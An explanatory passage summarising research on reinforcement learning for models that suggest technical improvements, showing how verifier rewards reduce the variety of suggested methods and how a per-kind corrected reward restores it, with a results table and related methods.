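Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, measured both the wording and the kinds of ideas. They trained models on the history of software projects to suggest technical improvements, such as changes to a product recommendation system. A second model, the verifier, predicted how well each suggestion would work and supplied the reward. During training with GRPO, measures of wording changed by only 2 to 8%, while measures of the kinds of method changed by 18 to 29%, towards less variety.

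A more accurate verifier made the suggestions less varied. When the verifier ranked pairs of suggestions correctly 55% of the time, the most common kind of method made up 49.1% of the suggestions. That share rose to 58.8% at 67% accuracy and 62.5% at 83%. Improving the verifier is therefore not enough to prevent repetition. An accurate verifier may correctly score one kind of method highest on average, but a generator rewarded for each suggestion separately will then write little else.

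Zou and colleagues changed the reward to prevent this. They labelled each suggestion by its kind of method and calculated the average reward for each kind. They then lowered the rewards for kinds with high averages and raised them for kinds with low averages, except that the best suggestion of each kind in a group kept its original reward. Better suggestions still earn more than others of the same kind, but a popular kind has less of a built-in advantage.

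They tested the method on suggestions for training a small language model faster. Each test case had eight suggestions:

| Training | Different kinds of method per eight suggestions | Share of the most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of past successes only | 3.68 | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 3.00 | 62.1% |
| GRPO with a bonus for less predictable wording | 3.00 | 64.3% |
| GRPO with the corrected reward | 3.79 | 33.5% |

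The corrected reward mainly prevented the loss of variety that GRPO would have caused. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the number of kinds of suggestion barely rose, although the suggestions were spread more evenly across them. The bonus for wording did not help here. It did help on suggestions for the recommendation system, but less than the corrected reward did.

When software implemented the suggestions for the recommendation system, at least one of the top three reduced the system's error in 83% of cases with the corrected reward and 79% without it, so quality did not fall. However, these are practical improvements to one company's system, and open research questions are harder to sort into kinds. The method also depends on a list of kinds made in advance, so it does not specifically encourage ideas that fit none of them.

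*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) applies a similar approach to problem solving, rewarding correct strategies more when they are rare among the answers to the same problem. The paper also describes an earlier method, DARLING, which rewarded quality and difference in meaning together and improved both of them in creative writing and competition mathematics. For research ideas, this would mean scoring each idea together with others from the same generator and rewarding a rare one only if it is also good.
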